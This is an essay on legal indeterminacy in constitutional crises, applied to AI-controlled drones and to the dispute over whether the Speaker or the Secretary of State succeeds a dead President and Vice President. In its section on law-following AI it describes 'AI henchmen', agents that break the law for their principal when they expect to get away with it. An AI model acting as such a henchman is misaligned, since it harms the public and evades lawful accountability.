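# Legal indeterminacy in constitutional crises and the limits of machine legal judgment

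## How the law can fail to say who is in command

Legal indeterminacy occurs when a country's constitution, statutes, court rulings and settled official practice do not fix one correct answer to a legal question. Lawyers mostly encounter it in court, where a judge settles the dispute by choosing a side. It is more dangerous when the question is who commands the armed forces, because each side may have the support of part of the army, and soldiers under orders usually have to act before any court hears the case.

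Suppose a constitution lets the legislature remove a president by a vote of "two thirds of the members". The chamber has 100 seats, and 64 members vote for removal. Six others posted letters of resignation the night before, but nobody has read the letters out to the chamber yet. The motion needed 67 votes and failed if the six are still members, but it needed only 63 and passed if they are not. The president stays in the palace, and the vice president takes the oath of office. Both then send orders to the same armed drones, whose makers designed the software to obey only lawful commands. The president orders the drones to surround the legislature, and the vice president orders them to stay on the ground.

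Each of the two is a claimant, a person or body that claims lawful command, and each quotes the constitution. If the drones obey neither, they stay on the ground, which is what the vice president wanted. So the software has to determine who is in command. Whether it can do so depends partly on the software, but first on the law. If the constitution leaves the question open, there may be no answer for a machine, or anyone else, to find.

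### Words with doubtful edges

Philosophers described this problem with words before lawyers did. Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian member of the Vienna Circle, argued in a 1945 paper that most words for things in the world have *Porosität der Begriffe*, or porosity of concepts. The English name, open texture, came from the philosopher William Kneale, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). Waismann thought that people define a word against the alternatives they have in mind, which leaves other possibilities uncovered. The definition of gold seems exact, for example, but it wouldn't settle whether a metal was gold if it passed all the chemical tests and gave off a new kind of radiation. *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) includes another of his examples, a cat that later grows to a gigantic size. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, because a vague word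 already has unclear cases, whereas an open-textured word may have been clear in every case so far and still be unclear in the next.

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the idea famous among lawyers in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), which imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction cannot settle the debatable cases, because it can start only after somebody has decided whether, for example, roller skates count as a vehicle. Hart thought the same was true of the "multidimensional generalities of a constitution". A sworn legislator at a desk in the chamber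 is clearly a "member", but it is debatable whether a legislator who has written a resignation letter that remains unread is still one.

Zeifert sees a difference of degree between Waismann's bizarre cases and Hart's ordinary ones, which any park keeper might meet. Constitutional disputes tend to fall between the two, because their elements (letters, votes, oaths) are all familiar and only the combination is new.

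In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argues that better drafting cannot remove all doubt, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want when an unforeseen one arises. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had chosen quiet over cars, but had not chosen between quiet and a child's electric toy car, because they had not thought of the toy. Similarly, the drafters who wrote "two thirds of the members" chose to make removal hard, but never considered how hard it should be on a morning when six people had half resigned. Rules about how to read rules reduce the doubt but cannot end it, since they too consist of general words that somebody has to interpret. Hart held that whoever applies the rule in such a case makes a choice, which may be reasonable and well argued but is not determined by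 the rule. He still held this view in the postscript to the 1994 edition, which *Hart on Judicial Discretion* quotes. It describes law as in places "indeterminate or incomplete", with judges using a limited power to make law in those places.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, doubted that even the core of a rule's meaning was settled. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample, in which some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a rule against vehicles in the park excludes the memorial. Fuller took the case to show that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. If that is right, a constitution can fail to identify a commander even where its words are plain, whenever following them would defeat their purpose. The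 example probably proves less than Fuller wanted. It shows that a rule's purpose can make it unclear how a plain word applies in an unusual case, but it gives no reason to doubt that the rule forbids driving an ordinary truck across the grass as a short cut.

### Several answers, or one that nobody has found

The people who might conceivably command the drones include the president, the vice president, the speaker of the chamber, the army chief of staff and a private citizen. The law is determinate if it rules out all but one candidate, underdeterminate if it rules out some but leaves more than one, and indeterminate in the most extreme sense if it rules out nobody. Lawrence Solum, an American legal theorist, drew the distinction along these lines in the 1987 article *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*. Broadly speaking, a question is indeterminate whenever more than one candidate remains, and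 underdeterminacy is the milder and much more common form.

The distinction matters because a machine that cannot identify who is in command may still be able to rule out some claimants. The law clearly excludes the football coach, and nearly as clearly the chief of staff. Laurence Tribe, who wrote a leading treatise on American constitutional law, similarly said that its earlier editions had assumed there were no provably right answers, "but there were clearly wrong ones". Ristroph (2009), in *Is Law?*, quotes the remark and reports that legal scholars have long accepted that constitutional decisions are at least underdetermined.

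Legal uncertainty, unlike indeterminacy, means not knowing the answer to a legal question, whether or not the question has one. Suppose the chamber's standing orders contain a forgotten clause under which a resignation takes effect when posted. Then the motion passed, the vice president has been in command since the oath, and every lawyer who argued otherwise was mistaken. Finding the clause in the archive would have resolved the uncertainty. If no such clause exists and nothing else in the law settles the point, more research would not help.

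A legal question with an uncertain answer and one with no answer look much the same to the people arguing over them. In both cases, competent lawyers disagree, both sides have arguments, and neither can show that the other has made a mistake. Ristroph notes that indeterminacy and disagreement are separate issues, even though each makes the other easier to see. A machine that finds the experts divided can therefore establish that the answer is uncertain, but not yet that there is no answer.

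### The test that officials share, and the methods they do not

So far the doubt has concerned one word in a constitution that everybody accepts. It can also become unclear what counts as law in a country. The rule of recognition is Hart's term for the practice by which a legal system's officials identify its law. The usual British example is that whatever the monarch in Parliament enacts is law. That rule exists, without any statute to make it valid, because judges, ministers and civil servants use it and criticise colleagues who do not.

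Hart's 1958 paper attacked an older theory that law is the command of a sovereign whom people habitually obey. A gunman also issues commands, but they are not law. And because a legislature's members change, people cannot have a habit of obeying each new member, but officials' acceptance of the rules for making law outlasts them. Similarly, soldiers obey a new president on the first morning, before any habit can have formed, because they accept the rule that put the president in office. But a rule that consists in a shared practice depends on officials continuing to share it. If half of them treat the chamber's resolution as final and the other half wait for the supreme court, they no longer share a test of what the law is, and Hart allowed that a rule of recognition could fall into doubt in this way.

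Long before matters go that far, lawyers who accept the same text part company over how to read it. An interpretive method is a rule for drawing meaning from legal texts, and four of them come up constantly:

- Reading by ordinary meaning gives the words the sense that a competent speaker would give them in that context. In everyday speech a person who has sent in a resignation has left, which favours the vice president.
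- Reading by original meaning gives them the sense that they had for the public when the provision became law, and looks for it in the dictionaries, debates and usage of the time. If resignations in those days took effect only once the chamber had heard them, the six were still members and the president wins.
- Reading by purpose asks what problem the provision was there to solve and prefers the reading that solves it. A two-thirds rule protects presidents from a passing faction, which again favours the president, though less firmly.
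- Reading by established practice looks at how legislatures, presidents and courts have long behaved under the provision, and lets a settled custom fix what the text leaves open. If the clerks have always dropped members from the roll on the day their letters arrive, the answer may turn on the morning post.

None of these is a fringe view, and the constitution in the example contains no rule for choosing among them. Real constitutions seldom contain one either. Justice Antonin Scalia told an interviewer that the justices of the US Supreme Court did not agree "on the basic question of what we think we're doing" when they interpret the Constitution. Sanford Levinson, a constitutional scholar, quotes the remark in *On "Constitutional Crises"* (2015), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. A reading is admissible if a competent lawyer could defend it in good faith, and the resignation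 case has at least two admissible readings.

### How much of the law is like this

Critical legal studies, a movement that took shape in American law schools in the late 1970s, took the most radical position, that practically all law is indeterminate. Its members built on the legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s, who had studied what courts actually did and found their decisions less logical than judges claimed in their opinions. The critical scholars argued that for every rule in a body of law, an advocate can invoke a counter-rule. Removal requires the votes of two thirds of a legislature's members, for example, but the legislature also judges who its members are. Contracts are binding, but courts will not enforce unconscionable ones. On this view, a capable lawyer can build a respectable argument for either side of any case, so something other than the law decides it.

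Solum replied to this in a 1987 article that relied mainly on easy cases. Every day people do countless things that no one could plausibly argue are illegal, and anyone who says that the law never constrains a result has to explain those cases away. Ken Kress made the same point in *Legal Indeterminacy* (1989), and argued that there are so many easy cases that the law is at most moderately indeterminate. Kress thought scholars overlook them because they mostly study appeals, and few people pay to appeal a question with an obvious answer. Hart had made a similar complaint about the realists. According to course notes from Pomona College, most laws apply quite clearly, which is why people find them easy to follow.

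Solum and Kress more or less won the academic debate. Ristroph reports the verdict that critical legal studies is "dead, dead, dead", which others attribute to Duncan Kennedy, one of the movement's founders. Ristroph adds that the academy has absorbed the movement's more modest claims about indeterminacy.

One critical argument holds up fairly well, however, and applies directly to crises. Joseph Singer, another critical scholar, had argued in 1984 that legal outcomes are often predictable, more because of lawyers' shared conventions than because of the rules themselves. Hart's view was similar. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes plain cases as the familiar ones in which people generally agree that the word applies. If clarity depends on agreement, an easy case can become hard within days, with no change to the constitution's text, because half the officials have stopped agreeing.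 Nobody had considered the status of unread resignation letters until control of the army depended on six of them.

Crises are also a poor sample for judging the law as a whole. Suppose that 10,000 questions about who holds which office arise in a country over the years, and that the law answers all but 100. Suppose too that rivals fight over one in ten of the open questions and one in 10,000 of the answered ones. About eleven fights result, ten of them over open questions. Anyone who studied only the fights would conclude that about 90% of the law of public office is indeterminate, when the true share is 1%. Historians rarely record the easy cases, such as when a president dies in front of witnesses and the army obeys the vice president.

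Command of an army is worth having whatever the law provides, so people will sometimes fight for it with no legal case. If rivals fight over one in a hundred of the questions the law answers, instead of one in 10,000, there are 99 fights in which the law is clear and ten in which it is not. Two claimants both citing the constitution is therefore weak evidence that the constitution leaves the question open. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people in that country defy clear law, which is a political question.

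### What makes a crisis constitutional

Journalists use the term "constitutional crisis" for almost any heated quarrel, so scholars who want to keep it useful have had to explain what makes a crisis more than a disagreement. In *Constitutional Crises*, Levinson and Balkin (2008) start from the premise that constitutions exist to keep struggles for power within legal forms. They define a crisis as a turning point at which the constitution is in danger of failing at that task, and they distinguish three types.

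In a type one crisis, leaders decide that an emergency requires them to break the constitution openly. The founding of the United States was such a crisis, according to Levinson's Cato Unbound essay. The Articles of Confederation allowed amendment only with the consent of all thirteen state legislatures, and the framers replaced them with a constitution that would take effect once conventions in nine states had approved it. When George Washington took office in April 1789, Rhode Island and North Carolina had not yet ratified it.

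In a type two crisis, everyone follows the rules and the result is disaster. *Our Continuing Constitutional Crisis* (2023), by Levinson's co-author Jack Balkin, gives the example of President James Buchanan, who held that secession was illegal and that a president could do nothing to stop it. The essay also mentions a special case in which the constitution appears not to specify who has power to act, so the government does nothing. Crises of this type rarely last, because somebody soon comes up with a legal theory that permits action.

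In a type three crisis, the parties disagree publicly about what the constitution means and go beyond lawsuits and protest marches to mobilising armies and using or threatening force. The two authors found only six American examples, which Blackman reproduces in *What is a constitutional crisis?* (2017). The earliest is the deadlocked presidential election of 1800, when states threatened to march their militias on Washington. The drone case could begin as the special kind of type two, in which a force does not move because nobody can tell whose orders count. It becomes type three as soon as a claimant tries to make the force move.

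The political scientist Keith Whittington classifies constitutional crises by what has failed. In *A Typology of Constitutional Crises*, a crisis of operation occurs when the constitution's procedures cannot resolve an important dispute. It may be practical, when a government cannot make the decisions a situation requires, or formal, when people follow all the correct procedures and reach conflicting results. Whittington says a constitution should let people determine, among other things, who is in charge and whose orders they have to obey. A crisis of fidelity occurs when important actors are no longer willing to abide by the constitution. Whittington later, and reluctantly, added the crisis of bad faith, in which they profess loyalty to the constitution while emptying it of substance.

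The clearest case of a dispute over command is a formal crisis of operation, in which two claimants can each point to a procedure that seems to put them in command. But an open legal question does not by itself make a crisis. Ristroph points out that if most constitutional questions are underdetermined, a loose reading of Whittington would find crises everywhere. Whittington had already excluded any gap that courts or other existing bodies can fill without extraordinary measures. Balkin agrees that contesting a disputed presidential action in court is "just litigation". Blackman would add the condition that somebody must at least have violated the constitution. That is hard to apply when command is in dispute. If the motion passed, the president is violating the constitution by giving orders, and if it failed, the vice president is. The condition also fits badly with type two crises, in which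 by definition everybody obeys the constitution.

Bad faith causes the most trouble for an outsider judging the dispute. A claimant with no case will use the language of one with a good case, which makes an easy question look hard. Balkin thinks observers can detect bad faith when the public justifications are implausible enough, and he sees President Trump's conduct after the 2020 election as an example. Whittington (2023), in *Bad Faith Constitutionalism*, is more doubtful. He argues that people may recognise bad faith abroad or in the distant past, but in their own controversies they are too quick to see it in opponents and too slow to see it in themselves. A machine might avoid this partisanship, or it might have learned it from the human writing it was trained on.

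### What it would mean for a machine to have a view

A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means. The term comes from *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, which proposes that AI agents be loyal to the people they serve only within the bounds of the law. The article contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law when doing so would benefit their principal and they expect to get away with it. It makes its strongest case for agents that exercise government power, because henchmen would resist officials' unlawful orders far less than human employees would. The article does not require perfect obedience to every law. It gives most weight to foundational parts, such as core constitutional and criminal law, and an agent may sometimes take an action that it judges might be illegal. The agent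 would read statutes and cases as a lawyer does, rather than rely on programmers to translate the law into code in advance, and could consult human lawyers in hard cases. How it should work out what the law requires when those lawyers disagree is a separate question.

For simplicity, *Law-Following AI* assumes a single human principal whose instructions the agent carries out. A dispute over command removes that assumption and can also make it unclear whether an order is legal. An order to surround a legislature may be lawful if it comes from the real commander, who is protecting the legislature, and criminal if it comes from a usurper. The software cannot first settle who its principal is and then check the order against the law, because the same law also determines who its principal is.

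The system would need a determinate view, meaning a single answer to who is in command. People call a view determinate for four different reasons. The law may fix the answer by ruling out every other claimant. The system may always give the same answer, however the question is worded and whichever claimant asks it. The texts and precedents may make one answer clearly more probable than its rivals, even if some doubt remains. Or the answer may bind others, as a settlement does, where a settlement is an authoritative decision that ends a legal dispute whether or not it is correct.

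Software can be consistent in naming a commander without having any legal basis for its choice. Suppose the programmers make the drones take orders from the claimant whose surname comes first in the alphabet. The software will name the same commander every time, so it will get a perfect score on a test that checks only for consistency. But in the resignation case, no law fixes that answer, no evidence supports it, and neither claimant has any duty to accept it.

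## A test case: the Speaker of the House or the Secretary of State

Suppose an attack kills the US President and Vice President on the same evening. The Speaker of the House resigns from Congress and takes the presidential oath, citing the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, which puts the Speaker next in line after the Vice President. An hour later the Secretary of State, the senior member of the late President's Cabinet, takes the same oath. The Secretary argues that this part of the Act is unconstitutional, because the Constitution lets Congress name only an "Officer" to act as President, and a legislator is not one. The Speaker orders the air force to bomb the country that seems to be behind the attack, and the Secretary orders it to ground its aircraft. The President is commander in chief, so whichever of the two lawfully acts as President commands the air force.

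The scenario is fictional but rests on a real legal dispute. Brian Kalt, a law professor who specialises in presidential succession, tells a similar story in *Constitutional Cliffhangers*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In his version, the Speaker wants to continue a war that the murdered President meant to end, and the Speaker's allies in Congress have stalled the vote on a new vice president. Kalt concedes that in most cases the public would accept the Speaker. The danger comes when a Secretary of State has a respectable legal argument and half the country is angry enough to want the Secretary to use it.

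### The clause and the Act

Article II of the Constitution allows Congress to provide for a double vacancy by passing a law "declaring what Officer shall then act as President". That officer serves until the disability ends or "a President shall be elected". Both claimants accept this but disagree about who counts as an "Officer".

Under Congress's current law, section 19 of title 3 of the US Code, reproduced in Justia's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024), the Speaker acts as President, but only "upon his resignation as Speaker and as Representative in Congress". If there is no Speaker, or the Speaker fails to qualify, the President pro tempore of the Senate acts as President and must also resign first. Cabinet members follow, starting with the Secretary of State, and a Cabinet member gives up the Cabinet post by taking the oath.

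A Cabinet member who acts as President can also lose the job. Section 19 ends that person's service once a "qualified and prior-entitled individual" is able to act. In practice, that individual must be a Speaker or a President pro tempore, because a higher-ranking Cabinet member cannot displace a lower-ranking one. Suppose both legislators decline on the first night and the Secretary of State takes over with everyone's consent. If the Speaker reconsiders a week later and resigns from Congress, command of the air force passes to the Speaker.

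The best-known case against the Act is *Is the Presidential Succession Law Constitutional?* (*Stanford Law Review*, 1995), by the law professors Akhil and Vikram Amar. It calls this displacement "bumping" and argues that it is unconstitutional in its own right. Article II lets the officer serve until the disability ends or an election takes place, and makes no exception for someone higher in the line of succession who later claims the office. A lawyer could therefore hold that the Speaker was eligible on the first night and still side with the Secretary a week later.

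The Secretary's claim also has a weak point. The Secretary of State is in the line of succession only because of the Act, so the Secretary has to argue that the provisions on legislators are void but the Cabinet list is still valid. If the whole Act were void, Congress would have named no successor. Most lawyers would probably conclude that the list is still valid, since Congress plainly wanted somebody to be in charge.

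### What an "Officer" is

In everyday English the Speaker seems to qualify as an officer. Under Article I the House chooses "their Speaker and other Officers", an odd phrase if the Speaker is not an officer. Elbridge Gerry, a former delegate to the Constitutional Convention, asked in the House in 1791 what the Speaker was, if not an officer.

The Amars answer that the Constitution usually uses "officer" in a narrower sense. They read "Officers of the United States", "civil Officers of the United States", offices "under the United States" and two similar phrases as describing the same posts, apart from a distinction between civil and military ones. Legislators are excluded because they may not hold an "Office under the United States" while they sit in Congress, and because they receive no commission from the president. In 1798, during the impeachment of William Blount, the Senate rejected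 the view that its own members were "civil Officers". If "Officer" in the succession clause is short for one of the longer phrases, the Speaker cannot act as President.

They add that the broad reading has an absurd consequence. Article VI mentions "Officers" of the states, so if any officer qualifies, Congress could put the Governor of Virginia next in line for the presidency. The law professor Bryan Wildenthal, in JURIST's *Speaker Pelosi Is Second in Line for the Presidency* (2020), accepts this consequence and is not troubled by it, since Congress would hardly ever do such a thing. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession—Congress Clause* (2025), Josh Blackman and Seth Barrett Tillman try to avoid it by reading "Officer" to cover every appointed federal post and the presiding officers whom the Constitution mentions, but neither governors nor ordinary members of Congress.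 The Amars considered this kind of compromise in 1995 and found the distinction "superfine".

Even so, they admitted that their textual argument was "not quite a slam dunk". John Manning, another law professor, replied in the same volume under the title *Not Proved*. As quoted in Georgetown Law's *Related Citations*, Manning agreed that an "Officer of the United States" cannot be a legislator, but thought that treating the bare word "Officer" as equivalent "should give us pause". He seems right to question that step, because the clause uses the shorter term when the longer one was available, and the Speaker is an officer in the ordinary sense. Ordinary meaning therefore favours the Speaker, but only moderately, because so much of the rest of the Constitution distinguishes officers from legislators.

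### The evidence from 1787 and 1792

The drafters used the longer phrase at one stage. On September 7, 1787, Edmund Randolph moved to let the legislature declare "what officer of the United States" should act as President, and the Convention agreed by six states to four, with one divided. Five days later the Committee of Style, whose job was to polish the text, returned a draft that said only "officer".

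Both sides accept this sequence but draw opposite conclusions from it. The Amars argue that the committee had no authority to change the substance, so the short word must mean the same as the long phrase. The Heritage Foundation essay argues that another vote later on September 7, which approved the clause on appointments, made "officers of the United States" mean people in appointed posts. Keeping "of the United States" in the succession clause would then have narrowed the group from which Congress could choose. On this account, the committee cut those words to preserve the clause's original meaning.

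Wildenthal would disregard the drafts because the Convention met in secret and the public that ratified the Constitution saw only the final text. The early Congresses acted openly, so what they did is better evidence of how the public understood it.

Before the delegates created the vice presidency, they had planned for the president of the Senate to succeed to the presidency. That idea may have carried over, and according to Goldstein (2022), it is one reason the President pro tempore was a logical choice in 1792. Gouverneur Morris objected to the plan in August 1787 and preferred the Chief Justice, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 97*.

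The First Congress could not agree on who should follow the Vice President in the line of succession. In the Second, the Senate passed a bill that named the President pro tempore and then the Speaker. Representative Jonathan Sturges called it unconstitutional because neither was an officer in the Constitution's sense. Theodore Sedgwick replied that "in common parlance" there was no difficulty. On February 10, 1792, the House voted 32 to 22 to replace both legislators with the Secretary of State. The Senate rejected the change, and on February 21 the House dropped it by a vote of 31 to 24.

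At least eight of the 32 must therefore have switched sides or stayed away within eleven days, presumably for reasons other than a new reading of the word "Officer". The Secretary of State was Thomas Jefferson, the great rival of Alexander Hamilton, who ran the Treasury. The Amars argue that Congress named legislators to avoid choosing between the two men, which makes the Act poor evidence of what the Constitution meant. But the vote of February 10 is also poor evidence for the other side, since Jefferson's friends had reasons to support him whatever they thought "Officer" meant.

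James Madison voted against the Act. In a letter to the Virginia judge Edmund Pendleton that day, he wrote that the bill "certainly errs" and that it "may be questioned whether these are officers, in the constitutional sense". The Amars take the letter to mean that Madison had concluded the law was unconstitutional. Blackman and Tillman suspect that he was mostly passing on arguments William Giles had made in the House, and they note that Congress can err without violating the Constitution. Madison's later conduct gives their reading some support. Brownell (2022), in *The Executive Branch's Longstanding Embrace of Legislative Succession to the Presidency*, finds no sign that Madison asked Congress to change the law when he was President, although both his vice presidents died and his party had huge majorities.

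George Washington, who had presided over the Convention, signed the Act. He vetoed a different bill on constitutional grounds a few weeks later, so he was at least willing to object. On balance, original meaning slightly favours the Speaker, but a reader who trusts the Convention's drafts more than the politics of 1792 could reasonably favour the Secretary.

### What the succession rule is for

The Secretary has a much better case from the Constitution's structure and purposes, and the Amars put most weight on it. Their best example is the trial of President Andrew Johnson in 1868. The vice presidency was vacant, so a conviction would have made Benjamin Wade, the President pro tempore, acting President. Wade voted to convict, and had apparently chosen a Cabinet. The Constitution has the Chief Justice preside when the Senate tries a president, because otherwise the Vice President would preside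 over a trial that could make him President. It would be strange to take that precaution but let the next person in line vote on the verdict.

The framers also rejected a system like Britain's, in which the legislature in effect picks the head of government. Congress chooses a president only if the Electoral College fails to, and only from the leading candidates, but the House can elect anyone as Speaker. Speaker succession can also give the presidency to the party that lost the last presidential election, whereas the dead President picked the Secretary of State and the Senate confirmed the choice.

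The 1947 Act makes the Speaker resign before acting as President, so a Speaker who stands in for a President who is ill for only two weeks loses both jobs. Madison held that a stand-in must keep the original office, because Congress may give presidential power only to an officer. On that view, a Speaker who stays in Congress breaks the rule against holding both posts, and one who resigns is no longer an "Officer". Wildenthal thinks it is enough that the person held the office when the vacancy arose. Brownell points out that the argument, if it works, also applies to the Secretary of State, because the Act makes Cabinet members resign too.

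Some purposes of succession law support the Speaker's claim. When President Truman asked Congress to change the law in 1945, there was no vice president, and next in line was a Cabinet member whom Truman could choose. He thought it undemocratic for a president to name a successor, and wanted an elected official, the Speaker, to come first. A succession law is also meant to put someone in command at once, without dispute. The Amars cite that aim to argue for reform in calm times, since even a little doubt about a new president's legitimacy does harm. On the night of the attack it is too late for reform, and the same aim favours the person the statute names.

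Some of the structural worries also have less force here, because both leaders are dead and cannot recover, and no one has been impeached. They still bear on what "Officer" means, because that meaning cannot change from one emergency to the next. Purpose and structure favour the Secretary fairly strongly.

### Two centuries of practice

Under the first Act, passed in 1792, only the President pro tempore and the Speaker were in line after the Vice President. Congress replaced them with the Cabinet in 1886. The 1947 Act restored them ahead of the Cabinet, this time with the Speaker first. Legislators have been in line for about 173 of the 234 years since the first Act.

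In the debate on the 1886 Act, senators talked mostly about policy, but several raised the constitutional question. Samuel Maxey cited Madison's letter, and George Hoar, who wrote the bill, found it "questionable" whether the Speaker was an officer of the United States. George Edmunds answered that the Constitution refers to the President pro tempore as an officer. The Act is weak evidence either way, because Congress could choose the Cabinet without conceding that it lacked the power to choose legislators.

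The doubts came up again before the 1947 Act passed. Acting Attorney General Douglas McGregor wrote to Congress that the clause does not qualify the word "officer", and that the law of 1792 showed how an early Congress had read it. The Amars call this reasoning "shoddy".

The executive branch had the most reason to resist the Speaker's place in the line of succession, because its own people lose the presidency when a Speaker takes over. Brownell searched the record from 1947 to 2021 and found nobody in the executive branch who had clearly and publicly rejected the Speaker's place. Several Justice Department opinions supported it, and one unsigned memorandum from the Eisenhower years set out both sides without reaching a conclusion. On the day President Reagan was shot in 1981, the deputy press secretary told reporters that the Speaker was next in line after the Vice President. Established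 practice strongly favours the Speaker, but it consists of statutes, opinions and emergency plans, and no Speaker has ever acted as President.

### Thirty years of argument

No court has ruled on the question, and Brownell reports that nobody has ever litigated it. The Heritage Foundation essay still lists the likely outcome in court as unresolved. Some judges have assumed an answer in passing. In 1998, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington described the Secretary of Agriculture as ninth in line, which is correct only if the line includes the Speaker and the President pro tempore. Because the case was about a criminal penalty, the remark is not binding.

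The Amars have probably had the larger following among scholars. Kalt wrote in 2015 that the consensus was against the Speaker, but prominent specialists have not fully accepted that view. John Feerick, who wrote a standard history of presidential succession, was "not entirely convinced" that the law was unconstitutional. Akhil Amar later allowed that legislators might succeed to the presidency in very unusual situations.

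Steven Calabresi, who joined Manning in replying to the Amars in 1995, has changed his position the most. Brownell counts that reply among the works that hesitate to call the Act unconstitutional or to predict that courts would strike it down. While the Supreme Court was considering whether Colorado could keep Donald Trump off its ballot, Calabresi wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump v. Anderson, Professor Akhil Reed Amar* that he had once agreed with the Amars but had since changed his mind. One of his new arguments is weak. He warned that if the presidency is an "Office under the United States", a Speaker who succeeded to it would unlawfully hold both that office and a seat in Congress, but the Act makes the Speaker give up the seat first. The Court decided the case in March 2024 without settling whether the presidency is such an office.

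The dispute almost mattered in October 2020, when President Trump spent three days in hospital with Covid-19 and Vice President Mike Pence had recently been near him. The Speaker was Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, and the Secretary of State was Mike Pompeo, a Republican. The law professor John Yoo found the Amars persuasive and wrote that Pompeo would become President if both men were lost. Wildenthal called the same argument "stunningly weak" and wrote that military commanders would have a duty to obey Pelosi unless the Supreme Court ruled otherwise. Party loyalty does not seem to explain such disagreements. The Amars insist in FindLaw's *constitutional accidents waiting to happen again* that their view is the same whichever party stands to gain, and Wildenthal, who defends the Speaker's claim, thinks that putting the Speaker in the line is bad policy.

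Congress could end the argument with a new statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Succession*, most people thought the subject was settled until the September 11, 2001, attacks showed that one strike might kill the leaders of both branches. Members introduced bills to revise the line of succession in several Congresses. Akhil Amar, in his congressional testimony *Presidential Succession Act*, supported reforms under which the successors "would clearly be officers" and bumping could disappear. The only change that passed in those years, according to a later Congressional Research Service report, added the Secretary of Homeland Security to the line in eighteenth place.

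### The same facts and two commanders

Suppose four lawyers are advising the air force on the night of the attack, and all of them sign a joint statement of facts. It covers the wording of Article I, Randolph's motion and the four missing words, the votes of February 1792, Madison's letter, Wade's vote, all three Acts and every Justice Department opinion. They still disagree about whom the pilots should obey. The lawyers who read by ordinary meaning and by established practice choose the Speaker, as does the one who reads by original meaning, after some hesitation. The lawyer who reads by purpose chooses the Secretary of State.

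All four have their facts right but disagree about which facts count and what they are evidence of, so a historian could not settle the dispute. One treats Wade's vote as nearly decisive, while another treats it as irrelevant. Calabresi has himself given both answers at different times, working from the same clause and the same votes of 1792.

The strengths in the table are judgements, and a careful reader might rate any of them one step higher or lower. Three of the four methods favour the Speaker, but no rule of American law makes a majority of methods decisive.

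| Method | Claimant it favours | How strongly | Main evidence on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Speaker | Moderately | Other clauses set officers apart from legislators |
| Original meaning | Speaker | Slightly | The drafters first wrote "officer of the United States", and Madison had doubts |
| Purpose and structure | Secretary of State | Fairly strongly | The Speaker holds elected office, and obeying the statute avoids delay |
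| Established practice | Speaker | Strongly | Only the Cabinet was in line from 1886 to 1947, and no Speaker has ever acted as President |

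## The view that the law runs out and success decides

The four lawyers advising the air force cannot agree whether its pilots should obey the Speaker or the Secretary of State. One explanation is that neither claimant lawfully commands yet, so their question has no correct answer yet. Suppose the pilots follow the Speaker, and within a year the courts are enforcing the Speaker's orders, foreign governments are receiving the Speaker's ambassadors, and the Secretary has retired. Legal historians will then write that the Speaker became acting President on the night of the attack. Had the pilots followed the Secretary, the historians would write that the Speaker never qualified, citing the same clause and the same votes of 1792. On this view, neither account was already true that night, and officials made one of them true afterwards by accepting the winner.

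The case for this view builds on Hart's point that a country's test of what counts as law exists only as long as its officials share it. In a deep crisis, officials disagree about the part of the test that would resolve the dispute. No further legal rule can determine which side is right, because that rule would itself be law only if officials accepted it. On this view, there is therefore no legal answer until one side gives way. Anyone who thinks there was a legal answer all along, as the philosopher Ronald Dworkin did, has to explain what made it correct at the time.

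### Courts that decide what the constitution is

Hart made a careful version of this argument in the last part of *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. British lawyers agree that Parliament cannot protect a statute from later repeal. But suppose Parliament passes an act under which no bill on engineers' pay can become law, and the act itself cannot be repealed, without the consent of the engineers' union. Some lawyers would say that Parliament has tried to bind its successors, which it cannot do. Others would say that it has only redefined what counts as Parliament for bills on engineers' pay, and that this is perhaps within its power. Hart wrote that on such points there may be "no answer—only answers", and he thought that neither side was clearly right or wrong.

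A court may one day choose between them, and its choice will then be the law. That looks circular, because the court gets its powers from the constitution whose meaning it is fixing. Hart replied that the circularity is harmless as long as most of the constitution is not in doubt. Judges have secure authority over a vast number of ordinary matters and can rely on it when they settle one fundamental point.

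Hart also doubted that any existing rule gives judges power over such points in advance. Sometimes judges simply decide, and people accept afterwards that they were entitled to. "Here all that succeeds is success," he wrote. In 1950, for example, the English Court of Criminal Appeal ruled that its own precedents did not bind it where a person's liberty was at stake. Before the ruling, nobody could have known whether the court had that power. Once other judges had followed it, lawyers could say that the power had always existed, though Hart thought this might be a "pious fiction".

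Hart was writing about the success of courts, not of armies, and he thought that a court could fail, as his example of South Africa showed. Under the South Africa Act of 1909, Parliament needed a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together to remove the voting rights of people in the Cape whom the state classed as Coloured. In 1951 the government took these voters off the common roll by ordinary majorities, and the country's highest court struck the law down. Parliament then made itself into a "High Court of Parliament" and reversed the judges, who replied that this was not a court and that its ruling was void. Each body was annulling the other's decisions by its own test of valid law. Hart observed that the issue had at one time threatened to be too divisive for any court to settle. The government won in 1956 by enlarging the Senate to get a two-thirds majority.

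Through all this, South African judges kept trying theft cases and enforcing contracts, and the army had one chain of command. A split over the ultimate test of law can therefore stay confined to one subject for years, though this is much harder when the subject is who commands the army.

Officials may not fully share a test of legal validity even in calm times. Friedman (2017), in *Judges, Social Rules and the Constitution*, interviewed 12 past and present justices of South Africa's Constitutional Court. The justices did not seem to agree on the ultimate criteria of legal validity. They saw fundamental differences in how their colleagues reached decisions and tended to celebrate those differences. Friedman takes this as strong evidence that Hart's theory does not explain South African law.

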